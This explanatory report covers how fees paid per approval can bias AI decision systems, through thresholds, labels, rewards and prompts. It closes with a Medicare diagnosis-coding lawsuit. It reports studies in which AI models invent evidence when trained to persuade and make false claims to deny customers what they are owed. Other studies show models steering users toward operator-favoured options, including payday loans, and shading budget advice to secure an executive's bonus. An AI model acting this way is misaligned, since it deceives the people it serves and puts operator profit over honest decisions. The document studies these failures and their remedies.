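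A penalty can also be too large. If the best threshold for everyone is 80 percent, the right penalty for this operator is $2,500. A $10,000 penalty, which corrected the operator paid for approvals, would make this one approve any claim with more than a 20 percent chance of being valid.

### Published models of pay for approval

The closest published model concerns drug companies. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that can pay $10 million for a trial in which an ineffective drug has a 5 percent chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a drug the company knows is ineffective loses $5 million on average, so no company does it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial makes an average profit of $40 million. If companies then test 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56 percent of approved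 drugs are ineffective. The regulator can make testing ineffective drugs unprofitable again by cutting their chance of approval to 0.5 percent.

This deterrent needs no penalty, because the company pays for the trial in advance and somebody else judges the result. But an operator that makes the decision itself would still earn more from a yes than from a no, even if it had to pay $50 to process each case, because it would have spent that money before deciding.

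*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to applicants who keep collecting data and stop when they choose. It uses a measure of evidence for which a worthless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a score of 20, however long testing continues. If entry costs $100 and reaching 20 pays $2,000, a worthless product earns back at most its $100 fee on average, so retrying can't make it profitable. The evidence has to come from new data, though, and running the same file through the same model again adds no information about the claim.

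Models of auditing give different results for contingent fees. Thoman (1990), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Optimal Audit Contracts*, found circumstances in which audits can be informative if fees must be fixed but not if contingent fees are allowed. In Mahieux's model, auditors who can earn extra by detecting misstatements work harder but become less independent.

Other forms of payment have their own problems. If an operator earns a flat fee and pays a penalty only for wrong yeses, its safest answer is always no. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging by the amount of text rewards wordy answers, while charging a subscription rewards cutting quality to save costs. The paper presents outcome-based contracts as an improvement.

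But someone has to verify the outcome. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) compared ways of paying AI agents and found that rewarding them for unverified claims of success cost the client money but had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. A fuller scheme raised verified success by 26.7 percentage points, but it also gave agents more authority on complex tasks, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the payment rule.

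## How can the fee get into the training data and the reward?

Somebody at the operator has to change a number to lower a threshold. A fee can also raise the scores during training, even at a firm where everyone wants the model to be accurate. Each past case in the training data has a label recording the right answer. The operator often supplies the labels and the reward, and then chooses which trained version to use.

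### Labels taken from past payments

The easiest label to collect is what happened to the claim. If the fund paid it, the file lists it as valid. Suppose that for this reason the operator's files list 20 percent of the invalid claims as valid, and make no mistakes about the valid ones. Among claims with a true chance p of being valid, the files then list this share as valid:

p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

A model that fits these labels perfectly gives a score of 60 percent to a claim whose true chance is 50 percent. In the relief fund, the groups with true chances of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent get scores of 36, 52, 68 and 84 percent. The second group now passes the unchanged threshold of 50 percent, so approvals rise from 500 to 750, as they did when the operator lowered the threshold to 30 percent.

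The operator's own tests won't reveal the problem. Of the 250 claims that the model scores at 52 percent, 100 are valid, but the files wrongly list 30 more as valid. The files therefore list 130 as valid, or 52 percent, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. The model still puts the claims in the same order, so a test of whether it ranks strong claims above weak ones gives the same result.

Exposing the error requires labels that don't come from the payment records. If an independent check of a sample found the 20 percent rate, the operator could correct each score by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8. This works only if the mistakes are spread evenly. If reviewers had wrongly approved mostly large claims, which earn the most under a percentage fee, the same correction would leave the scores for large claims too high and make those for small claims too low.

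### Cases where nobody learns the answer

Many cases have no reliable label, because the earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set out for machine learning in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, researchers learn little about everyone else.

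The problem is common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes it among neurological patients, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit, financial auditing and diagnosis among the affected fields.

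Lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so their data doesn't show who was wrongly refused. Suppose a model gives 500 applicants a 60 percent chance of repaying when the true figure is 90 percent. A lender that requires 80 percent refuses all of them, and its data never shows that 450 would have repaid. The data does include defaults by approved borrowers, so retraining on it mostly corrects the model for being too generous. The missing data can also help an operator that wants more approvals, because nobody has the repayment records to disprove a claim that the refused applicants were good risks.

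In the relief fund, the missing answers hide wrong approvals, because hardly anyone appeals an approval. Suppose every wrongly refused claimant appeals and wins, and the files record every other decision as correct. With the threshold at 50 percent, the system approves 150 invalid claims, and all 150 go into the files as valid, so an operator that measured its accuracy from those files would find no wrong approvals.

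This can make the effect of a temporary change permanent. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold to 30 percent during a busy month and later trains a new model on that month's files. Every claim in the 40 percent group passed and nobody appealed, so the files list all 250 as valid. The new model will score such claims at close to 100 percent, so they will still pass when the operator puts the threshold back to 50 percent.

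Statisticians can often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the cases that most resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why standard corrections often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. If a lender has refused every applicant of a certain kind, the data contain no similar borrowers to give extra weight to.

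De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' own decisions where experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if they agree because the answer is clear. But reviewers whose employer earns a fee for each yes might agree because of the fee, and the model would then learn the fee's influence as if it were expertise.

Another approach is to estimate how refused applicants would have done from the records of accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states the assumption that accepted and refused applicants who look alike in the data would have repaid equally often. A loan officer who refused people because of something that wasn't in the file would break this assumption. A lender can avoid relying on it by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it has to bear the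 losses.

### A reward that includes the fee

Even with perfect labels, the reward can push the reported probabilities upward. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a common measure for probabilities. It is the squared difference between the reported probability r and the truth, which is 1 for a valid claim and 0 for an invalid one. Lower scores are better. A report of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the claim is valid and 0.49 if it isn't.

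For a claim with a true chance p of being valid, the average score is:

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term is the uncertainty in the case itself, which no report can remove. The term (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so an honest report gets the lowest, and therefore best, average score. If p is 70 percent, reporting 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, while reporting 90 percent scores 0.25.

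Now suppose the operator also rewards high scores, since they bring in more approvals. It adds a fee f multiplied by r, and gives accuracy a weight of λ (lambda). Training then tries to make this as large as possible:

f × r − λ × [(r − p)² + p × (1 − p)]

Raising r brings in more of the fee at a constant rate f, and costs accuracy at a rate of 2λ × (r − p), which grows as the report moves away from the truth. The best report is the one where the two rates are equal:

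r = p + f / (2λ)

With f = 1 and λ = 5, every score rises by 10 percentage points, up to the limit of 100 percent. A claim with a 50 percent chance of being valid gets a score of 60 percent. Doubling λ, the weight on accuracy, halves the shift, but no weight removes it. This inflation is easier to catch than inflation from bad labels because, if the labels are true, the operator's own calibration test will show that only half of the claims scored at 60 percent were valid.

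If the fee instead depends on crossing a threshold, as when each approval earns $100, inflating a score that already passes earns nothing extra. For a claim below the threshold, the score with the highest reward is either the true probability or exactly the threshold. With the same numbers and a threshold of 50 percent, moving the score to the threshold increases the reward for any claim with more than about a 5 percent chance of being valid, because 5 × (0.50 − 0.05)² is roughly 1, the size of the fee. All 1,000 claims in the relief fund would pass. To limit the effect to claims within 10 percentage points of the threshold, the operator would have to raise the weight on accuracy from 5 to 100.

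### Choosing the version that earns the most

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep one. Versions with the same overall accuracy can differ in how often they output yes, because one may produce more false yeses and fewer false noes than another.

Suppose an operator earns a fee for each approval and has ten equally accurate candidate models, whose approval rates differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It tries them all and launches the one that brings in the most revenue, which will be the most lenient. If the approval rates are normally distributed, the highest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 percentage points, above the mean. On 100,000 claims with a $100 fee per approval, that adds about 3,000 approvals and $300,000 in revenue, though nobody intended to be lenient.

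Testing 100 candidates instead of ten would increase the bias only to about 5 points, but four releases would add about 12 points if each started from the previous winner and varied around it by the same amount. The bias disappears if whoever chooses sees the candidates' accuracy but not their revenue.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on real users that shows how choosing a model by its popularity could go wrong. The developers trained two versions of a chatbot to attract more "love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared them with the original. The moderate version got 9.7 percent more of these reactions and the aggressive one 28 percent more. A team that looked only at the reactions would have launched the aggressive version, even though it had also started ending conversations unnecessarily.

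### Moloch's Bargain

In the best-known experiment on training a model for commercial success, El and Zou (2025) at Stanford trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Their paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing honesty or safety.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 as characters from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

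El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that won. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources for each job, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o, flag harmful texts. These are the results for text feedback:

| Job and harm | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Flagged before | Flagged after |
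|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou found that populist language in the campaign statements rose from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly more common but stayed below 2 percent. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, and fell only for disinformation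 in Llama's social media posts.

The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. It says that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Each "sale" is also a simulated customer's forced choice between two pitches.

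Some of the increases are small enough to be noise. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing was from about 23 flagged pitches to 27 out of 1,024, and when GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its count ranged from 18 to 26. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much less likely to be noise, because it went from about 17 posts to 49 and the counts barely varied across repeated checks. But GPT-4o flagged any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation, so the measure covers little besides invented figures.

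The simulated audience is the experiment's main weakness. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, calls the small number of AI personas "a significant limitation". El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, by 18 and 19 percent on average, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent. The kind of harm training produces therefore seems to depend partly on the audience.

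They also tested one of the models on people. In 925 choices between two pitches, 38 people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness was real, although the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent when each person made many of them. It doesn't show that real customers would keep rewarding false claims, because the participants never received the product and so couldn't find out that the case wasn't silicone and return it.

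An experiment with a simulated audience can show that training on the audience's approval alone is enough to make a model less truthful, even if nobody asks for this and the model is told to stay faithful to the source, but not how large the effect would be in a real market with refunds, complaints and lawsuits. A claims system also decides people's cases rather than persuading them, so it doesn't need to win anyone over if the operator's records already count each approved claim as a success.

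### Later experiments

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and strengthens those that earn a high reward. Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and another AI model played a juror. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when the prosecutor had made something up.

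When a juror started out 10 percent sure of guilt, the smaller of the two main models raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after it. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Teaching the models to recognize invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but hardly changed how often they used forbidden tactics. Reducing the reward each time a model used a forbidden tactic worked better and cut the number of these tactics by more than half. This penalty plays the same role as λ in the formula above, and it had a similar drawback, because the models' persuasiveness improved much less. It also depends on a judge that can recognize the bad behavior, which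 an operator doesn't have if its files list wrong approvals as valid.

In a customer service experiment, by contrast, training a model to favor the company's preferred outcome barely changed how often it made false claims. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested AI agents on requests for refunds, deposits and insurance payments that the customer was clearly owed, while the prompt gave the agents a private business reason to refuse. After checking that each model knew what the customer was owed, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to favor conversations that ended the way the company preferred. The model made false claims in 51 percent of cases before training and in 50 to 53 percent afterward, depending on the method. Training on conversations in which the customer got what they were owed reduced the rate to 40 percent with the most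 effective method.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that any training on the company's preferred outcome makes a model more dishonest. The training was small, and only 10 percent of the untrained model's practice conversations ended in the company's favor, which left few examples to learn from. The researchers counted false statements, which wouldn't show whether a model had learned to refuse more customers without lying more.

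### Do real operators train models on their fees?

There is no public evidence that a lender, claims reviewer or diagnosis-coding firm has fine-tuned a decision model (trained an existing model further) on the fees it earns. This is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because operators have little reason to publish their labels or rewards.

The closest known example is Intercom, which charges a fee for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. Fin answers customers' questions and doesn't rule on claims or loans. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained Fin's new model, Apex 1.0, with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive said that under this pricing "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates".

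Intercom also bills for customers who leave without saying whether the answer helped. Under its billing rules, Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation, but a customer who gives up and phones the business instead would presumably still count. Suppose Fin fails to solve 100 problems and 20 of those customers leave without a word. If the training data treated every billed resolution as a success, 20 percent of the failures would be mislabeled, the same error rate as in the relief fund.

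It isn't clear that the training data do this. On its website for Fin, Intercom said its custom models would learn from "every successful resolution" but did not define success. VentureBeat reported that the training also taught the model to distinguish customers whose problems were solved from those who were still frustrated, which would help reduce the error.

Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says one large client's resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 percent overnight with the new model. Some of that increase could in principle come from customers who left without an answer. For the next version, Apex 2.0, Intercom used the stricter measure of confirmed resolutions, which excludes customers who said nothing. Its page on the Fin models reports that Apex 2.0 had 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations, or made-up statements.

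## Do models lean toward the operator's profit when the prompt mentions it?

An operator can change a language model's answers by editing a sentence in the system prompt, without the data and time that retraining takes. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model reads before each case or conversation. The operator writes these instructions, and customers normally never see them. Developers also train models to give them priority over what a customer writes, as Jiang, Li and colleagues explain in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

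A company that tells its staff to watch the profit margin will probably put the same instruction in its system prompt. Information about a fee can also reach the model without anyone asking for more approvals, for instance when the prompt lists the partners that pay a commission or the file contains the operator's contract. Researchers test whether such passages change the model's answers by running the same task with and without them.

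### A goal of maximizing profit

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So had eight models review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document described a possible safety problem and included a reassuring comment from an employee. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the number that required a report to the board. In another, seven of twelve near-misses had happened on a shift that worked a fifth of the hours, and the manager attributed this to the shift's good reporting habits.

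A third of the trials used a plain prompt. Another third added a paragraph that made maximizing the company's profitability the model's "primary objective" and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. The last third also listed the costs of each kind of mistake. A panel of three AI models judged the answers, and one of the three was also among the eight models tested.

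Across 3,600 trials, the profit goal made models dismiss the risk 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended telling the board in 60.5 percent of trials with the profit goal, compared with 74.4 percent with the plain prompt. When the prompt listed the costs of both mistakes, the shift toward dismissing the risk was still 5.4 points, and models recommended telling the board in 66.0 percent of trials.

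Individual models varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk 20.7 points more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed. An operator or a payer would have to test its own model to know how it responds.

The profit goal also made models rate the same facts as less severe. In the relief fund, this would be like inflating the scores as well as lowering the threshold. So acknowledges a more innocent explanation. The form didn't say whether "severity" meant danger to people or to the business, and a model told to think about profit could reasonably choose the second meaning. The fall in reports to the board is harder to explain this way.

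A follow-up with four models compared different goals. Growth and efficiency goals each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and a profit goal raised them by 8.3. A safety goal raised them by only 0.6, well within chance. The paper concludes that the direction of the goal matters, rather than just the presence of one. But asking for "reasonable diligence", which doesn't mention money, raised dismissals by 6.1 points. Although this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, it suggests that some models may be reacting to business language in general.

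Another possible objection is that a company which asks for profit and gets fewer warnings has got what it asked for. The paper's reply is that the prompt also told the models not to miss serious risks. The objection is even weaker for the relief fund, because the operator writes the prompt but the fund bears the losses.

The effect appears only in doubtful cases. When a document described an obvious fire-safety violation, every model reported it regardless of the prompt. If the relief fund's system reacted like the average model here, and only on the 500 claims scored at 40 or 60 percent, the operator would gain 34 approvals and $3,400 in fees. Lowering the threshold to 30 percent gained it 250 approvals and $25,000, but an outsider would notice that more easily than a sentence in the prompt.

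### A bonus mentioned in the file

In a second study, *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much an invented company should spend on a $75,000 research program or an $80,000 advertising campaign. They told the models to be objective and did not instruct them to pursue money. According to a document in the file, the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to pass that target in half the trials and was $30,000 short in the other half, where cutting the spending could secure the bonus.

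The system prompts differed only in two sentences, which specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive cut an additional 8.1 percent of the budget, or roughly $6,000, compared with 3.5 percent for those reporting to the board and 4.3 percent for those reporting to the auditor. Some extra caution near an income target may be sensible, so the study estimates loyalty to the boss as the 3.8-point difference between the chief executive and auditor figures.

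That estimate is statistically weak. If the reporting line made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would still occur about 6.5 percent of the time (one-sided p = 0.065). Counting gaps in either direction raises the figure to 12.9 percent.

There is better evidence that the models were responding to the target itself. The extra cuts appeared under all three reporting lines, and they disappeared in a placebo test about a $75,000 machine, whose purchase doesn't reduce operating income under accounting rules. Funding the research at $45,000 would cover the $30,000 shortfall exactly, and models reporting to the chief executive chose that figure in 30 of 320 trials, compared with 13 of 320 for models reporting to the auditor. Neither group chose it when the bonus was safe. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance.

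In a follow-up with four models, So and Imas kept the reporting line fixed and changed who would benefit. The extra cut was 12.2 percent of the budget when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 percent when it went to another executive. It was 13.6 percent when they replaced the bonus with an earnings target for the company. The size of the cut therefore depended on who benefited, but the beneficiary didn't have to be a person. This matters for operators because their fees usually go to a firm.

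The average is weak evidence about AI models in general, because the researchers chose the eight after pilot tests to include both responsive and unresponsive ones. How strongly a model responds to one prompt also doesn't predict how strongly it responds to another. For example, o4-mini changed the most under a profit goal but showed no effect in the main bonus experiment.

### Sponsored flights and books

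Travel advice is closer to the case of an operator paid for each yes, because a booking site earns a commission only if the customer buys. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they worked for a site sponsored by certain airlines, and suggested favoring those airlines. The customer was choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

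Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. The models were prompted to do this, so the rates partly measure how readily they follow instructions.

The size of the commission seems to matter much less than the request. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and varied the commission for one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising it from 1 to 20 percent, or from $13.50 to $270 on a $1,350 ticket, changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, sometimes downward. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share by about 80 points.

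In the formula for the operator's threshold, by contrast, a larger fee always lowers the threshold. If other models behave the same way as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small fee in the prompt could bias the answers as much as a large one. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and Wu and colleagues also found little consistent response to the commission across their models. They noted that some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate could hardly increase.

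The replication's most worrying result involved a user who described being in financial distress. The prompt told models to promote three payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o brought up such a loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by searching for keywords, so the totals could include warnings against a lender, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare.

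For the flight results, an AI judge decided what each reply recommended. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, GPT-4o counted 47 percent as sponsored recommendations, another judge 65 percent and a third 71 percent. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable than these rates, because the same judge scored the replies to both prompts.

People follow such advice when a model tries to persuade them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored. When using a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when using a chatbot instructed to promote them. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally persuasive.

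The instruction to persuade made most of the difference. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent of people chose one, not significantly more than with the search engine. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do when an operator asks it to persuade, rather than what it does when it only knows about a fee. People also had little at stake. About two-thirds took $1 when offered it instead of the book they had picked.

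*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) reports a smaller simulation in which AI models played the travelers. They accepted offers 7.7 percentage points more often when the messages were written with the commission in mind than when they were plain descriptions.

### Newer models with a hidden goal

In the most recent study, Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions, including some about insurance, money and health. They asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, and kept only the questions on which it had a clear preference. They then made promoting the other option the operator's goal. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times, but when told to promote the voucher, it suggested the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

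When the prompt gave no goal, the nine open models steered customers toward the operator's option in 13.9 percent of replies. This rose to 54.1 percent when the prompt stated the goal and 69.3 percent when it also offered the model 100 points for success. The points are the closest thing to a fee in this study, but the same prompt also told the model to consider what the customer wanted and feared, so we can't attribute the whole second increase to the reward.

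Google's three Gemini models followed a stated goal in 86.5 to 91.4 percent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, steering customers toward the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any version of the prompt. Newness alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash are both 2026 models. The study included no models from Anthropic.

### No test yet of a fee per approval

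No published experiment seems to have put a fee per approval into the prompt of a model that decides claims, loans or diagnoses. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests whether models correctly decide 3,780 auto, property and health insurance cases. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether models discriminate when they approve loans and prioritize emergency patients. The customer service experiment described earlier gave agents a business reason to refuse insurance payments rather than approve them.

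The missing test would be simple to run. Researchers could take the cases in *InsClaimBench*, which come with reference answers, and add a sentence saying that the operator earns $100 for each approval. They could then count how many wrong approvals the sentence adds. A claims model returns an explicit decision, so the test wouldn't need an AI judge.

The result is hard to predict from the existing studies, which mostly used small or older models, invented companies and a single short file. A real claims system may read many documents and ask for more. Written policy terms could also leave a model less room to favor the operator's profit than an open question about research spending does.

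One reason to expect a larger effect here is that the claimant wants the same answer as the operator. In the flight experiments, a sponsored recommendation hurt the customer, and models often held back from making it when the customer was poor. Sympathy for a claimant in need would instead push the model toward approval, and the fund that loses money isn't part of the conversation.

### Which changes to the prompt helped

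So and Imas provide the most useful evidence on remedies. They added one sentence at a time to the prompt of models reporting to the chief executive. Without any remedy, the extra cut was 9.7 percent of the budget in the four models they could compare directly.

| Added instruction | Extra cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7% |
| Expect an outside review | 11.1% |
| Consider all stakeholders | 10.3% |
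| Identify conflicts of interest first | 7.3% |
| Treat the $250,000 bonus as a conflict that must not influence the advice | 1.9% |

Only the last instruction clearly worked, reducing the effect by 81 percent. The changes with the others were small enough to be noise. General reminders to be fair may fail because the model doesn't connect them with the bonus, whereas the successful instruction specified exactly what to ignore. The comparison is flawed because the trials without any of these instructions ran in April and those with the successful one ran in July, and providers may have changed the models in between.

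In the flight experiments, telling the model to act only for the customer had mixed results. In the replication, it reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent. But in the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often with this instruction in nearly every version of the test, frequently more than 90 percent of the time. An operator that added the instruction without testing it could make the problem worse.

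Customers did better by adding their own instruction. When they asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0 percent of the time, down from 46.9 percent, and the two OpenAI models never did. Part of the drop comes from the request itself, because it tells the model to choose by price and the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. Such an instruction would also be of little use in the relief fund, where the claimant has no reason to ask for a stricter decision.

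Disclosure to the customer had less effect. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 percent who did so without a warning.

Letting a model reason longer may help in some cases. In a small preliminary test, the effect of a profit goal on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 at the highest reasoning setting. But reasoning made models recommend sponsored flights to well-off customers 17.5 points more often on average.

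The simplest precaution is to keep the fee out of the prompt, including any documents the model reads, since deciding whether a claim is valid doesn't require seeing the operator's contract. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the auditor mentioned the bonus in 41 percent of their explanations, although nothing in their instructions told them to consider it.

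## What has happened where more diagnoses bring more money?

In parts of the US health system, the diagnoses on a patient's record determine how much an insurer or a hospital receives. Software that searches records for extra diagnoses is therefore a decision system that brings in more money when it finds one. Firms were running such systems more than a decade ago on much simpler software than today's. Lawsuits have revealed some of their methods in detail.

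### How Medicare Advantage pays for illness

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people who would otherwise have ordinary Medicare, and Medicare pays the insurers a monthly amount for each member. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most by avoiding sick people. Medicare therefore multiplies a base rate by a risk score that accounts for age and certain serious conditions.

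According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2021), one version of the formula adds 0.118 to the score for diabetes without complications and 0.368 for diabetes with acute complications. At a base rate of $1,000 a month, the first diagnosis is worth $1,416 a year and the second $4,416, so replacing the first code with the second earns the insurer $3,000 more a year for the same patient.

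Medicare calculates each year's score from the previous year's diagnoses, so insurers stop being paid for a lifelong condition if no doctor records it for a year. Insurers therefore have a fair reason to search for conditions that doctors forgot to record. But a diagnosis counts only if the record of a visit that year shows that the condition mattered to the patient's care. CMS estimates that it pays insurers $10 billion a year for diagnoses without such support, Healthcare Dive reported.

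### DxID's share of new diagnoses

Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York, set up DxID in 2011 to look for diagnoses that would raise the payments it received. DxID also worked for other insurers, including Group Health Cooperative in Seattle. Most of what the public knows about DxID's methods comes from the Justice Department's complaint, which quotes company emails at length, but the case never went to trial.

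DxID took up to 20 percent of the extra revenue. Its founder and chief executive, Betsy Gaffney, told Group Health, "There is no upfront fee, we don't get paid until you get paid." DxID's review of 2010 visits added 4,946 diagnoses, which brought Group Health $12.3 million, or about $2,500 per diagnosis. DxID's share was nearly $2.5 million, or about $500 per diagnosis. The review of 2011 visits brought Group Health another $20.4 million and earned DxID a fee of $4.1 million.

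The software only picked out patients whose records suggested a high-paying condition that no doctor had recorded. Human coders then read the records and decided what to add, following a written policy. Some of the evidence they used had been entered automatically, because a medical record system can fill in a patient's "problem list" with old conditions or with ones it predicts from prescriptions.

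The written policy in effect set a low threshold for reporting a diagnosis. Coders were to accept a chronic condition from a problem list even if nobody had treated it that year, and DxID also accepted an old heart attack from an electrocardiogram alone. One patient saw an ophthalmologist in November 2010 about glaucoma and cataracts. DxID used that visit to report pancreatitis, which another doctor had put on the patient's problem list in 2009. DxID also reported major depression in an 87-year-old man whose doctor had written "Depression resolved".

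Group Health's own staff noticed the problem. They reviewed 20 of DxID's additions before submitting the first batch, and by the Justice Department's count at least 17 broke the coding rules. A year later, Group Health's clinicians checked 47 diagnoses of an old heart attack and concluded that 33 of the patients had never had one. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because a true diagnosis can still break the coding rules if it is badly documented. The second rate also comes from a type of diagnosis that was already in dispute, so it probably overstates DxID's overall error rate.

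A human check had worked, but managers at Group Health overrode it and submitted the diagnoses anyway. The executive in charge of submissions wrote that "all the patients probably didn't have an MI" (a heart attack), but that the company should "let it ride".

They had a reason to, because Group Health kept 80 percent of the extra money and DxID got 20 percent. Paying DxID a flat fee instead of a contingency fee would have left the insurer's incentive in place, but it might still have helped, because much of the pressure came from DxID. When Group Health hesitated over old heart attacks, Gaffney sent estimates of what those diagnoses were worth, which a reviewer on a flat fee would have had less reason to do.

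### Forms sent to doctors months later

About half of the money that DxID brought Independent Health came from a second method, asking doctors to add diagnoses that their records didn't support. DxID sent the doctor a form with a list of conditions to tick, up to a year after the visit, and paid $25 for each form. If the doctor didn't fill it in, DxID staff could go to the office, tick the boxes themselves and ask the doctor to sign.

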